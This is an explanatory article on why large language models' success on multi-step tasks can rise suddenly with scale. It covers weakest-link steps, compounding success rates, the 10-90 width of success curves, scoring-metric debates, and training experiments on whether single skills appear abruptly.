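# Weakest-link steps and sharp capability thresholds as AI models scale

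## Tasks with several required steps, and why success can look sudden

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers have improved these models largely by making them larger and training them for longer, and the models' general skill at predicting text grows smoothly as a result. But performance on a particular task may stay near zero across several model sizes and then rise steeply at the next size.

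One possible reason success can look sudden is that many tasks count as done only if every part is right. A sum of two long numbers is wrong if a single digit is wrong, and a correct result is of little use if the next program cannot read its format. A model that does four parts of such a task well and the fifth badly will fail almost every attempt. When a larger model learns the fifth part, most attempts succeed, and someone looking only at the final scores sees a jump.

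### Scale and the success curve

*Scale* means either the size of a model or the amount of computation used to train it, depending on the study. Researchers measure size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic operations. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that the two usually grow together. An exception they give is the pair of models Chinchilla and Gopher, which took similar amounts of computation to train although Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters.

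A success curve plots the share of attempts that succeed against the logarithm of scale, so each equal step to the right multiplies scale by the same factor. Some critics have blamed the logarithm for the apparent jumps. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei answers that developers do increase scale by multiples (Google's PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), and that a jump in arithmetic performance between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible on a linear axis.

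### Emergent abilities

The usual term for these jumps comes from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a plot of success against scale, performance stays at the level of random guessing up to some critical scale, then climbs well above that level. Under this definition, nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the flat part of the curve.

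Arithmetic is the standard example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about 2·10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models did so at 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters), so the critical scale depends on the model family as well as the task. For three-digit addition alone, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

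Those last figures also show that a published curve may rest on very few measurements. The third model is more than thirteen times the size of the second, and no model between them was tested, so accuracy could have climbed steadily or all at once. Wei grants that testing more model sizes might reveal a smooth climb, but he replies that nobody could have predicted it from the flat stretch before it. Word in Context, a test of the meaning of a word in its sentence, supports his point. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on it, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google later passed the test with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, without any major change of architecture.

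### The scoring argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced the jumps to the way researchers mark answers. Their argument starts from a smooth quantity, the probability that a model gets a single token right. A token is the unit in which a model writes, such as a word fragment or a digit. They suppose that for a model with N parameters this probability is

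p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c positive and α negative,

which rises gently towards 1 as N grows. If the answer has L tokens, and the marker gives credit only when all of them are right, then accuracy is roughly p(N) multiplied by itself L times:

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L.

Three models that get a single digit right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time will get a whole five-digit answer right about 3%, 17% and 59% of the time. Their average number of wrong digits per answer falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The whole-answer accuracies assume that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say this assumption is false, but defend it as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves.

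They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match marking, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they marked the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must be changed to get the correct answer, improvement was gradual. They also enlarged the test sets, because a test of a hundred questions can hardly distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. With more questions, the small models scored above chance. Lastly, they found that over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under either exact-match or multiple-choice marking.

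Multiple-choice grading and exact match produce jumps in different ways, and only exact match involves several parts. A multiple-choice answer scores 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain over a short period. Exact match can produce a jump without such a threshold, because the chance of a fully correct answer is the product of the chances of getting each part right.

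Wei and colleagues had already warned in their paper that scoring long answers by exact match may make many small, compounding improvements look like emergence. They thought this explanation was incomplete because it doesn't explain why accuracy on the intermediate steps rises above chance. Wei later added the more practical objection that giving partial credit for answering 37 to 15 + 23 does not measure whether the model can add, since the person asking wants 38. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), makes the same objection to edit distance. If the correct sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 differs by one token but is wrong by 7,000.

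By 2026, few researchers who study the question fully defend either position. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored two exam-style benchmarks by the probability a model gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, and still found a jump. It came when the model's general prediction error fell below a certain value. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many copies of the same small models from different random starting points. The copies fell into a successful cluster and a failed one, even under continuous scores, but the chance of landing in the successful cluster changed gradually with scale. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues saw the probability of the correct token jump between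 two saved stages of a single training run. Because this jump occurred over training time, it is only indirect evidence about scale.

Berti and colleagues, however, describe a statistical analysis of two sets of public models, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. But pooling so many different models could blur a jump that happens at a different scale in each model family. The most recent overview, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that nobody yet knows how to tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

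### Steps and their success rates

For tasks with several required parts, the multiplication in the scoring argument reflects the task itself as well as how it is marked. Windows on Theory makes this point about reasoning, where a model has to get a sequence of things right and one error can send it completely off track. More lenient marking would not make the finished work more usable. But the formula p(N)^L gives every part the same success rate, and the parts of real tasks are seldom equally difficult. Dropping that assumption requires a few definitions.

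A *step* is a part of a task that a model must do correctly for the task to count as done. The *step success rate* is the probability that a model does one step correctly, given that it did the earlier steps. *End-to-end success* is the probability that it completes the whole task correctly in one attempt. For a task of n steps with success rates p₁, p₂, …, pₙ,

end-to-end success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

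The equation is exact when the rates are defined conditionally in this way, because it is then the chain rule of probability. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies the rule to questions that require several linked inferences.

*Compounding* is the special case in which the steps are independent, so one can measure each step by itself and multiply the results. When steps are not independent, this estimate can be far off, because a later step starts from whatever the earlier ones left behind. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) cautions that success rates measured on standalone inputs may not hold in that setting. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test built from long chains of calls to software services, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when tested on each one separately. Twenty independent segments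 at that rate would give 35% end-to-end success, but the model achieved 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the marking, which checks only the final result and the earlier results it depends on. Some segments were therefore not required steps in the sense used here, and a mistake in one of them did not affect the score.

The *weakest-link step* is the required step with the lowest step success rate for a given model. End-to-end success cannot exceed this rate, however good the model is at the other steps. *LEAD* (2026) gives a clear example from two puzzles that take many moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step in puzzles of up to 12 discs. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but in the larger puzzles a few had error rates above 50%. These hard steps often differed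 between models. The weakest link therefore depends on both the model and the task, and it can shift to a different step as models grow.

The *10–90 width* of a success curve measures how sharply it rises. It is the factor by which scale must grow for success to rise from 10% to 90%, or the logarithm of that factor. A small width means a sharp rise. If a family of models reaches 10% at 10²² FLOPs and 90% at 10²⁴, the width is a factor of 100, or 2 in powers of ten. Biochemists use the same two percentages to describe how abruptly a cell responds to a signal, as in *An ultrasensitive sorting mechanism for EGF Receptor Endocytosis*. The width doesn't depend on where on the scale axis the rise happens, so success that only starts to rise at a large scale can still rise gradually.

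### Two causes behind similar scores

Two imaginary families of models, each with a smaller and a larger member, attempt a task of five steps. In case A, the larger model is better at all five steps. In case B, the smaller model is already nearly perfect at four steps, and the larger model improves only on the fifth.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: success rate of each of the five steps | 0.60 | 0.95 |
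| **Case A: end-to-end success** | **8%** | **77%** |
| Case B: success rate of each of the first four steps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Case B: success rate of the fifth step | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| **Case B: end-to-end success** | **2%** | **86%** |

In case A, the end-to-end success rate rises from 0.60⁵ = 0.08 to 0.95⁵ = 0.77. In case B, it rises from 0.99⁴ × 0.02 = 0.02 to 0.99⁴ × 0.90 = 0.86. Both families go from almost useless to mostly reliable, and nobody could tell from these scores alone which had five mediocre steps and which had one bad one. If the fifth step in case B had instead risen from 0.08 to 0.80, its end-to-end scores would be the same 8% and 77% as in case A.

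The causes matter when someone tries to improve the smaller model. Making one step perfect raises end-to-end success from 8% to 13% in case A, while making the fifth step perfect raises it from 2% to 96% in case B. Something like case B may explain one of the best-known jumps, which occurs on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. MMLU requires both knowledge and an answer in the prescribed format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump to the format.

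Partial credit does not distinguish the two cases well. The average step success rate rises from 60% to 95% in case A and from 80% to 97% in case B. Both look like steady progress. The rise is smaller in case B, even though one of its steps has gone from near-certain failure to near-certain success, because averaging over five steps shrinks that change to a fifth of its size. A smooth partial score can therefore hide an abrupt change in one step, which only the success rates of the separate steps would reveal.

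The table doesn't show how much larger the second model is than the first. Learning the fifth step in case B might take a doubling of scale or a thousandfold increase, and learning the five steps in case A might take just as large an increase. Without knowing the difference in scale, we can treat a low score followed by a high one as evidence that the rise came late, but not as much evidence that it was sharp. Whether a weakest link makes the rise sharper or only later is still an open question.

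## The mathematics: how sharp a curve does a hardest step produce?

How sharply end-to-end success rises depends on how each step's success rate grows with scale and on how the steps combine. Researchers usually assume a simple formula for a single step and use it to calculate the success rate of the whole task. The most common choice is a power law, which lets them calculate the 10–90 width exactly.

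### Steps that improve at the same rate

Suppose a model of scale N does a step correctly with probability

p(N) = exp(−c N^−a),

where c and a are positive numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues used this formula for a single token, with slightly different symbols. Once a model is good at the step, its error rate is very nearly c N^−a. This is a power-law error, meaning that it shrinks in proportion to a fixed negative power of scale. With a = 0.5, for example, a model 100 times larger makes a tenth as many errors. The exponent a is the pace at which the step improves, and c reflects how hard the step is to begin with.

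If a task has n independent steps of this kind, their probabilities multiply:

end-to-end success = exp(−n c N^−a).

Success is 10% where n c N^−a equals −ln 0.1 = 2.303, and 90% where it equals −ln 0.9 = 0.1054 (ln is the natural logarithm). To get from one to the other, N^a has to grow by a factor of 2.303 / 0.1054 = 21.85. Therefore

10–90 width = 21.85^(1/a).

The width of the rise does not depend on n or c. They only set where the rise happens, since success reaches 50% at N = (n c / ln 2)^(1/a). With a = 0.5, the width is about 480-fold whether a task has one step or a thousand, but going from one step to ten moves the midpoint to a scale 100 times larger.

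The steps don't have to be equally hard. If they share the exponent a but have different constants, the sum of the constants replaces n c. A task with nine steps of c = 1 and one step of c = 91 therefore has the same curve as a task with a hundred steps of c = 1. The hard step delays success a great deal but doesn't change how sharply it rises. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives its scaling law for whole tasks this way, by adding the losses on an answer's tokens and assuming that they all shrink at the same rate.

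The calculation contradicts a common account of emergence. In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined 24 models from four families and found that the chance of ranking the correct next token first closely follows the power-law formula. They raised this chance to the power n to get the chance of n correct tokens in a row, and concluded that a larger n sharpens the transition. But when scale is plotted on a logarithmic axis, a larger n moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. On a linear axis, it spreads the rise over a wider range, because the scales at which the rise starts and ends grow by the same factor.

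Longer tasks can still look more abrupt in a plot, because any plot covers a limited range of models and so shows only part of the same underlying shape. When a = 0.5, success on a single step climbs from 10% to 90% over a 480-fold range of scale. Over the same range, success on ten such steps goes from one in ten billion to 35%. The single-step plot climbs steadily, while the ten-step plot stays flat and then rises suddenly.

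The size of the exponent therefore matters much more than the number of steps. For ranking the correct token first in ordinary text, Yue and colleagues estimate an exponent below 0.1, which gives a width of more than 20 trillion-fold, far more than any family of models covers. The accuracies on three-digit addition cited in *Large Language Models and Emergence* rose far faster. For the rise from 8% to 80% between the two larger models, the formula gives an exponent of about 0.93 and a width of about 27-fold. The two smaller models give an exponent of 0.78, so the formula fits only roughly. Multiplying the success rates of several digits cannot turn an exponent of 0.1 into one of 0.9, so if the formula is even approximately right, the models' success on individual digits must have improved much faster than their prediction of ordinary text.

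There is some evidence for the formula on practical tasks too. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average of −log(pass rate) on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, falls approximately as a power of training computation, although larger models occasionally do worse on individual problems. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses the same power law plus a constant for errors that remain at any scale. If that constant exceeds 0.105, the success rate never reaches 90%, so the 10–90 width is undefined.

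### One limiting step

Now suppose that a model is almost certain to do every step but one. End-to-end success is then nearly equal to the success rate of the remaining step, and so is its width:

| Exponent of the limiting step | 10–90 width |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7-fold |
| 1 | 22-fold |
| 0.5 | 480-fold |
| 0.2 | 5 million-fold |

A developer who makes each model ten times larger than the last could go from almost complete failure to almost complete success in one generation if the exponent is 2, but would need nearly seven generations if it is 0.2. The hardest step for small models can have either exponent, so identifying the weakest link is not enough to predict a jump.

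This approximation holds at the top of the curve only if the other steps almost always succeed. If nine other steps each succeed 99% of the time, they all succeed together 91.4% of the time, so the limiting step must reach 98.5%, instead of 90%, before the whole task reaches 90%. For a limiting step with a = 2, the width grows from 4.7-fold to 12-fold. With eleven other steps at 99%, the task never reaches 90%. Small remaining errors in easy steps hardly affect the start of a rise, but they can greatly prolong its end.

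### Required steps that improve at different rates

Between these two cases lie tasks whose steps all matter and improve at different rates. Hu and colleagues proved a general result about them, their Theorem 2. They plot

F = ln(−ln success)

against x = ln N. On this plot the curve exp(−c N^−a) becomes a straight line, F = ln c − a x, which falls as success rises. The steepness of the fall is the exponent. If F bends so that it falls ever more slowly (a convex curve), improvement is slowing down relative to a power law. If it falls ever faster (a concave curve), improvement is accelerating, and Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence".

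The theorem states that if every required step follows a power law, with its own constant cᵢ and exponent aᵢ, then F for the whole task is convex. To prove it, write kᵢ = cᵢ e^(−aᵢ x) for the contribution of step i to −ln success. The contributions of independent steps add up, so

F(x) = ln(k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ).

Let wᵢ be the share of step i in that sum. Since each kᵢ changes at the rate −aᵢ kᵢ, differentiating gives

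F′(x) = −(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ).

The effective exponent of the whole task is therefore an average of the steps' exponents, in which each step counts in proportion to its share of the remaining trouble. Differentiating again gives

F″(x) = (w₁a₁² + … + wₙaₙ²) − (w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ)².

This is the variance of the exponents under the weights wᵢ. A variance is never negative, so F is convex, and it is a straight line only if all the exponents are equal. (Hu and colleagues get the same inequality from Cauchy–Schwarz.)

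As N grows, the contributions with large exponents shrink fastest, and the weight shifts to the step with the smallest exponent. Improvement on the whole task slows towards that step's rate. That step eventually has the largest remaining error and becomes the weakest link, even if another step was hardest at the start.

The effective exponent is an average, so it always lies between the smallest and largest exponents among the steps. The 10–90 width of the whole task therefore lies between the widths of the fastest- and slowest-improving steps. For example, two steps with c = 1 and exponents of 1 and 0.25 have widths of 22-fold and about 230,000-fold on their own. A task that requires both has a width of about 10,000-fold, and its effective exponent falls from 0.66 at 10% success to 0.25 at 90%.

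Hu and colleagues measured accelerating curves on some tasks and used the theorem to reject multi-step reasoning as the cause. Their argument assumes that each step follows a power law. If one required step accelerates and the model is already nearly perfect at the others, the whole task accelerates too. So the theorem rules out an accelerating curve when every step follows a power law, but not when one step is abrupt. Training experiments could test whether single steps are ever abrupt.

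### Alternative routes

Theorem 3 of Hu and colleagues covers the opposite arrangement. A model may have several ways to complete a task, such as recalling an answer or working it out. An alternative route is a second way that avoids a given step. Suppose each route i succeeds with probability exp(−cᵢ N^−aᵢ), and the model always uses its best route. Then

F(x) = minimum over i of (ln cᵢ − aᵢ x),

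because the route with the highest success has the lowest value of F. Each expression in the brackets is a straight line, and the minimum of straight lines is concave. To see why, take any point between two scales x and y. The value of each line there is a weighted average of its values at x and y, and these are at least F(x) and F(y). Every line, including the lowest one, is therefore at or above the same weighted average of F(x) and F(y), which is the definition of a concave curve. Wherever two lines cross, the one that falls more steeply takes over, so improvement accelerates.

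As an example, suppose the two routes succeed with probabilities exp(−3 N^−0.1) and exp(−30/N), where N is the number of parameters in billions. At 1 billion parameters, the first route works 5% of the time and the second practically never. At 13 billion, both work about 10% of the time. The second route then raises the success rate to 50% at 43 billion and 90% at 285 billion, where the first route would still succeed only 18% of the time. Success doubles over the first 13-fold increase in scale and rises ninefold over the next 22-fold increase. Someone who had tested only models below 13 billion parameters could not have fitted the second route, because its contribution would have been invisible.

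Hu and colleagues describe this rule as majority voting among circuits inside the model, but their formula takes the best circuit, and a majority vote would need a different formula. They call their test of the hypothesis superficial because it consisted of fitting two-route curves to the data. Repeated attempts have a similar effect on the exponent. In both *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* and *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), success improves faster with training computation when a model gets more attempts and one correct attempt is enough.

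Many real tasks can be done by several routes, each with several required steps. The success rate is then the largest of several products, one for each route. It can rise more slowly as the hardest step limits one route, then faster again when a route without that step becomes better.

### Steps with S-shaped curves, independent or not

A power law is not the only plausible curve for a single step. Another common choice is the logistic function,

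p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x),

where x is the natural logarithm of scale, measured from the point at which the step succeeds half the time. It rises symmetrically, with a tail at the bottom as long as the one at the top. It reaches 10% at x = −ln 9 and 90% at x = ln 9, so its log-width is 2 ln 9 = 4.39, which corresponds to an 81-fold increase in scale.

For n independent steps of equal difficulty, success is p(x)^n, and one finds the width by solving p = 0.1^(1/n) and p = 0.9^(1/n) for x:

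| Number of steps | Log-width | Width as a factor | Delay of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 81-fold | none |
| 10 | 3.20 | 24-fold | 14-fold |
| 100 | 3.10 | 22-fold | 144-fold |
| No limit | 3.08 | 21.85-fold | no limit |

Here compounding sharpens the curve, but its width cannot fall below ln 21.85 = 3.08. When a task has many steps, the model must be nearly perfect at each one to succeed at all, so only the top end of the single-step curve matters. The logistic error there is close to e^−x, which is a power-law error with an exponent of 1, so 21.85 appears again. Most of the sharpening comes from the first few steps, and after ten or so, additional steps do little except delay the rise.

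If all steps have the same slope, a single much harder step makes the rise more gradual than compounding ten equal steps does. The model has mastered the nine easy steps before the hard one starts to succeed, so the log-width goes back to 4.39. The hard step would need a slope at least 1.37 times as steep as before to match the sharpness of ten equal steps.

Dependence between steps has the same effect. If the ten steps succeed or fail together, for instance because they all depend on whether the model has understood the question, then the task succeeds exactly when any one step does. Its success rate equals the minimum of the step success rates, and the log-width is 4.39 however many steps there are. For identical logistic steps, the rule that a chain is as strong as its weakest link therefore gives a less sharp curve than multiplication, although people sometimes use that rule to explain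 sudden jumps.

These two rules also bound the success rate of tasks in general. When each step's success rate is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, the success rate of an n-step task lies between the lowest step rate raised to the power n and the lowest step rate itself. If the weakest of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the task succeeds between 59% and 90% of the time.

When rates are measured on each step separately, the lowest rate is still an upper limit, but the product is only an estimate. Ten steps at 95% each give 60% if they are independent, 95% if they always succeed or fail together, and 50% in the worst case, where failures never coincide. The product is a lower limit only if success on some steps makes success on the others more likely. Success can also fall below the product. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models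 long, repetitive tasks with a single right answer. Accuracy fell faster with length than independent steps would predict, and past a certain length it dropped sharply. On such tasks, multiplying success rates measured on short pieces will overestimate success on the whole.

All of this assumes that every step is required. For tasks with a pass mark, the curve gets sharper as the task gets longer, because random errors cancel out in a long average. *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (2025) proves that if a job counts as done when its average error stays below a limit, the probability of success jumps from near zero to near one around a critical level of ability, and that the jump is sharper for larger jobs. A task of 100 independent logistic steps has a log-width of about 0.5 if only half of them must be right, compared with 3.10 if all of them must be.

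### Strict thresholds

The calculations so far treat each step as a matter of chance. The strict threshold model instead uses one number for the system's ability and one for each step's difficulty, with no randomness. The system completes a task exactly when its ability exceeds the difficulty of the hardest step. For any one task, success jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so the 10–90 width is zero.

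Researchers seldom plot one task, however. They plot average success over many. Suppose each task has n steps whose difficulties come independently from a distribution F, where F(x) is the share of steps with a difficulty below x. (This F is unrelated to the one in the theorems.) A system of ability x completes a task if all n difficulties lie below x, and the probability of that is

average success = F(x)^n.

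This has the same form as compounding, with F(x) in place of the step success rate. The two models can produce the same average curve even when the underlying behaviour differs. At an average of 50%, a system that compounds chances may succeed on half of its attempts at each task, whereas a strict threshold system always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest.

Separating the two requires running each task many times, as Hu and colleagues did for individual HumanEval problems. On one problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% to 80% across models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, with rates such as 5%, 35% and 57% in between. A strict threshold would allow only 0% and 100%, so the threshold model is false for that problem, though it may be a fair approximation where single-task curves are much narrower than the spread of difficulty between tasks.

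How the width of the average curve changes with n depends on how often very difficult steps occur (the upper tail of F). The table compares three distributions. Their units differ, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Distribution of step difficulty | Width, n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (in standard deviations) | 2.56 | 1.49 | 1.08 |
| Logistic (slope of 1) | 4.39 | 3.20 | 3.10 |
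| Heavy tail (share of steps harder than x is 1/x²) | 2.1 | 7.6 | 24 |

If step difficulty follows a normal distribution, extremely difficult steps are so rare that the hardest step in a long task has a fairly predictable difficulty. The hardest of 100 steps is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above average, give or take 0.5. Models therefore become able to complete different tasks of the same length at similar ability levels, and the curve gets sharper as tasks get longer. But it sharpens slowly, and at a million steps it is still about 0.6 standard deviations wide.

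If step difficulties follow a logistic distribution, whose tail shrinks exponentially, the width of the success curve settles at a constant as tasks get longer. With still heavier tails, longer tasks have flatter curves. This is because a few of the tasks contain a step far harder than anything in the others, and average success rises slowly towards 100% as systems master those steps one at a time.

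The power-law curve from the start of this section, exp(−c N^−a), fits the same scheme. As a distribution of difficulty over N, it is the Fréchet distribution. The maximum of n draws from it has the same distribution as one draw multiplied by a constant, which also explains why extra steps moved the curve without changing its width on a logarithmic axis.

Little is known about which tail real tasks have. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a pattern in many benchmarks where most capable models soon solve a large share of the items, but a small hard remainder stays unsolved for a long time. A heavy tail would produce this pattern, but it is weak evidence about the steps inside a task, because it concerns the difficulty of whole items, which benchmark designers choose deliberately. The distribution of difficulty also varies between benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026)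 finds that tasks in several benchmarks, including CoreBench Hard and SciCode, are concentrated towards the hard end. In another benchmark, the easiest tasks cluster at pass rates of 70% to 100%.

### Clustered difficulty

Difficulties may also come in clusters, which makes the average curve look like a staircase. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark reach 50% success at N = 1 and the other half at N = 10,000, and each half goes from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold increase in N. The first half reaches 90% by N = 6.6, and the second half does not reach 10% until N = 3,000. Between those two points, scale grows more than 450-fold, but the benchmark score rises only from 45% to 55%. The 10–90 width of the whole benchmark is about 72,000-fold, compared with 22-fold for each half. A plateau like this appears whenever the gap between clusters is wide compared with the rises.

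Clusters among the steps of a task have a stronger effect, because a single hard step is enough to block the task. Suppose 90% of all steps belong to an easy cluster and 10% to a hard one, and a model has mastered only the easy cluster. In the strict threshold model, it completes 90% of one-step tasks, 35% of ten-step tasks and 0.5% of fifty-step tasks. For the longest tasks, nearly the whole rise in success comes when the model masters the hard cluster, and the rise is abrupt if the steps in that cluster are similar in difficulty. This is the clearest case in which a rare kind of hard step produces a sudden jump on a long task.

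*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) describes a more detailed model with the same behaviour. In it, a language model acquires skills at 100 levels of difficulty and can combine two skills at the same level if a chain of links connects them. Links become more common as the language model grows. Once the skills at a level have more than one link each on average, a large connected group forms, and the language model can combine any skills inside it. With scale, performance rises in a steep step if a task draws on a single level, smoothly if the mixture of levels has one broad peak, and in stages separated by plateaus if it has three separate peaks.

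In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) compare the predicted staircase with the best reported scores on the MMLU exam, which have levelled off in a similar way. The resemblance is only visual, and the answer format could instead explain MMLU's jump. They conclude that a plateau suggests further jumps are possible. That follows only if a harder cluster exists and larger models can reach it. Scores also level off when the remaining questions have wrong answer keys, or when models have reached an error rate that scale does not reduce.

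*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the answers of many models to estimate each question's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Some benchmarks have questions that are nearly alike in both respects, while others have questions that vary widely. The average curve for a uniform benchmark should be about as steep as the curve for a single question. On a varied benchmark, the average curve will be flatter and will reveal little about how abruptly models learn any single question.

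Averages can also mislead in the other direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that if scores on easy questions stall or decline while scores on hard ones improve, the total can stay flat and then rise suddenly, even though neither group shows a jump. Plotting the groups separately avoids this problem.

Even with separate groups, progress on the hardest questions needs careful interpretation, because the largest gains move from easy questions to harder ones as ability rises and models have little left to gain on the easy ones. *CurveShift* (2026) shows that a single ability growing over time is enough to produce this shift. It estimated the ability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and used those estimates to predict results on the hard ones. Newer models beat the prediction by about 0.40 logits on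 the hardest problems, enough to raise a success rate of 10% to about 14%. This extra gain was clearly visible only when models worked without the software that lets them act as agents. It applies to hard problems with short solutions, so it may not extend to tasks with many steps.

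## Training experiments on single abilities: does one step appear abruptly?

A task's hardest step makes the whole task's curve sharp only if that step's own success rate rises steeply. To see whether the success rate of any single ability rises this way, researchers have trained small networks on artificial tasks and followed individual predictions through the training of language models. In this work, "abrupt" can mean either that one network acquires an ability within a small part of its training run, or that success goes from rare to usual over a small range of sizes among fully trained networks. Most of the experiments measured the first, but only the second corresponds to a 10–90 width in model size.

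### Discrete skills and a smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that everything a network learns comes in indivisible skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a skill or lacks it. It learns the skills in order of how often they help with prediction, and these frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most useful skill matters for a share

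pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

of all predictions, where α is positive. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) from b to a wherever the skill applies. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + constant × n^−α.

The average falls smoothly because each new skill affects only a small share of predictions. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, C, a network with N parameters has room for N/C skills, and the part of the loss above a falls as N^−α. The k-th skill appears all at once, at N = kC, even though the overall curve is very gradual.

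Michaud and colleagues built a task with this structure, called multitask sparse parity. The network receives a string of bits. One part indicates which of 500 subtasks to do, and the other contains 100 random bits. For each subtask, the correct answer is whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, and the network has to discover which three. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so some come up far more often than others.

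On each subtask, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped, while the average loss over subtasks fell roughly as a power law. Michaud and colleagues saw this pattern whether they increased training steps, the amount of training data (10,000 to 5 million examples) or the width of the network (10 to 500 neurons in its single hidden layer). Each subtask had a rough network size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. The results for size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the random starting point affects which skills a network learns. The data experiments all used the same starting point, so they could not show that variation.

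Parity is an extreme choice of skill, however, because knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help. The unknown third bit still leaves odd and even equally likely. An ability may not have such a plateau if partial knowledge improves the answer. The experiment therefore shows that abrupt skills can add up to a smooth loss, but it is weak evidence that the skills in natural language are abrupt.

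### Predictions that depend on one skill or many

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models, a family of openly released language models, on about 10 million tokens of natural text. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, though on some it dropped at one particular size.

They borrow two terms from genetics, calling a prediction monogenic if it depends on a single skill and polygenic if many skills each improve it a little. If the skills behind a polygenic prediction appear at very different model sizes, the prediction improves gradually even though each skill is all-or-nothing. If they appear at similar sizes, it can still improve abruptly. Each of these skills helps even without the others, unlike the parts of a task that requires several abilities together.

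Most steps in real tasks probably resemble the polygenic tokens, since they involve more than one piece of knowledge. Michaud and colleagues are also cautious about the monogenic tokens. They had one training run per model size, so an apparent jump could come from a lucky run, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might explain most scaling more simply than many hidden skills would.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, saw more stepwise learning in newer models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and found that the loss usually fell in one localised drop. This pattern appeared across training steps, amounts of data and 60 models of about 400 million to 6 billion parameters. They could use the distribution of drop times and one average drop shape to reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell.

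The two results conflict less than they seem to. An S-shaped curve has only one drop, so the fit captures only the largest one. The models of Wang and colleagues also spanned a narrower range, 12-fold in computation per token compared with more than 300-fold in parameters in the Pythia study, so a token that improves at several widely separated sizes may show only one of these improvements in their data. The reconstruction is also weak evidence about how sharp the drops are, because moderately gradual drops would add up to nearly the same total when spread over a range much wider than any one of them.

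The drops were also small, with a median of about 0.8. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a drop of that size means the probability of the correct token rose about 2.3-fold. A rise from 10% to 90% would take a drop of 2.2. A step may therefore still be far from reliable after a localised fall in loss.

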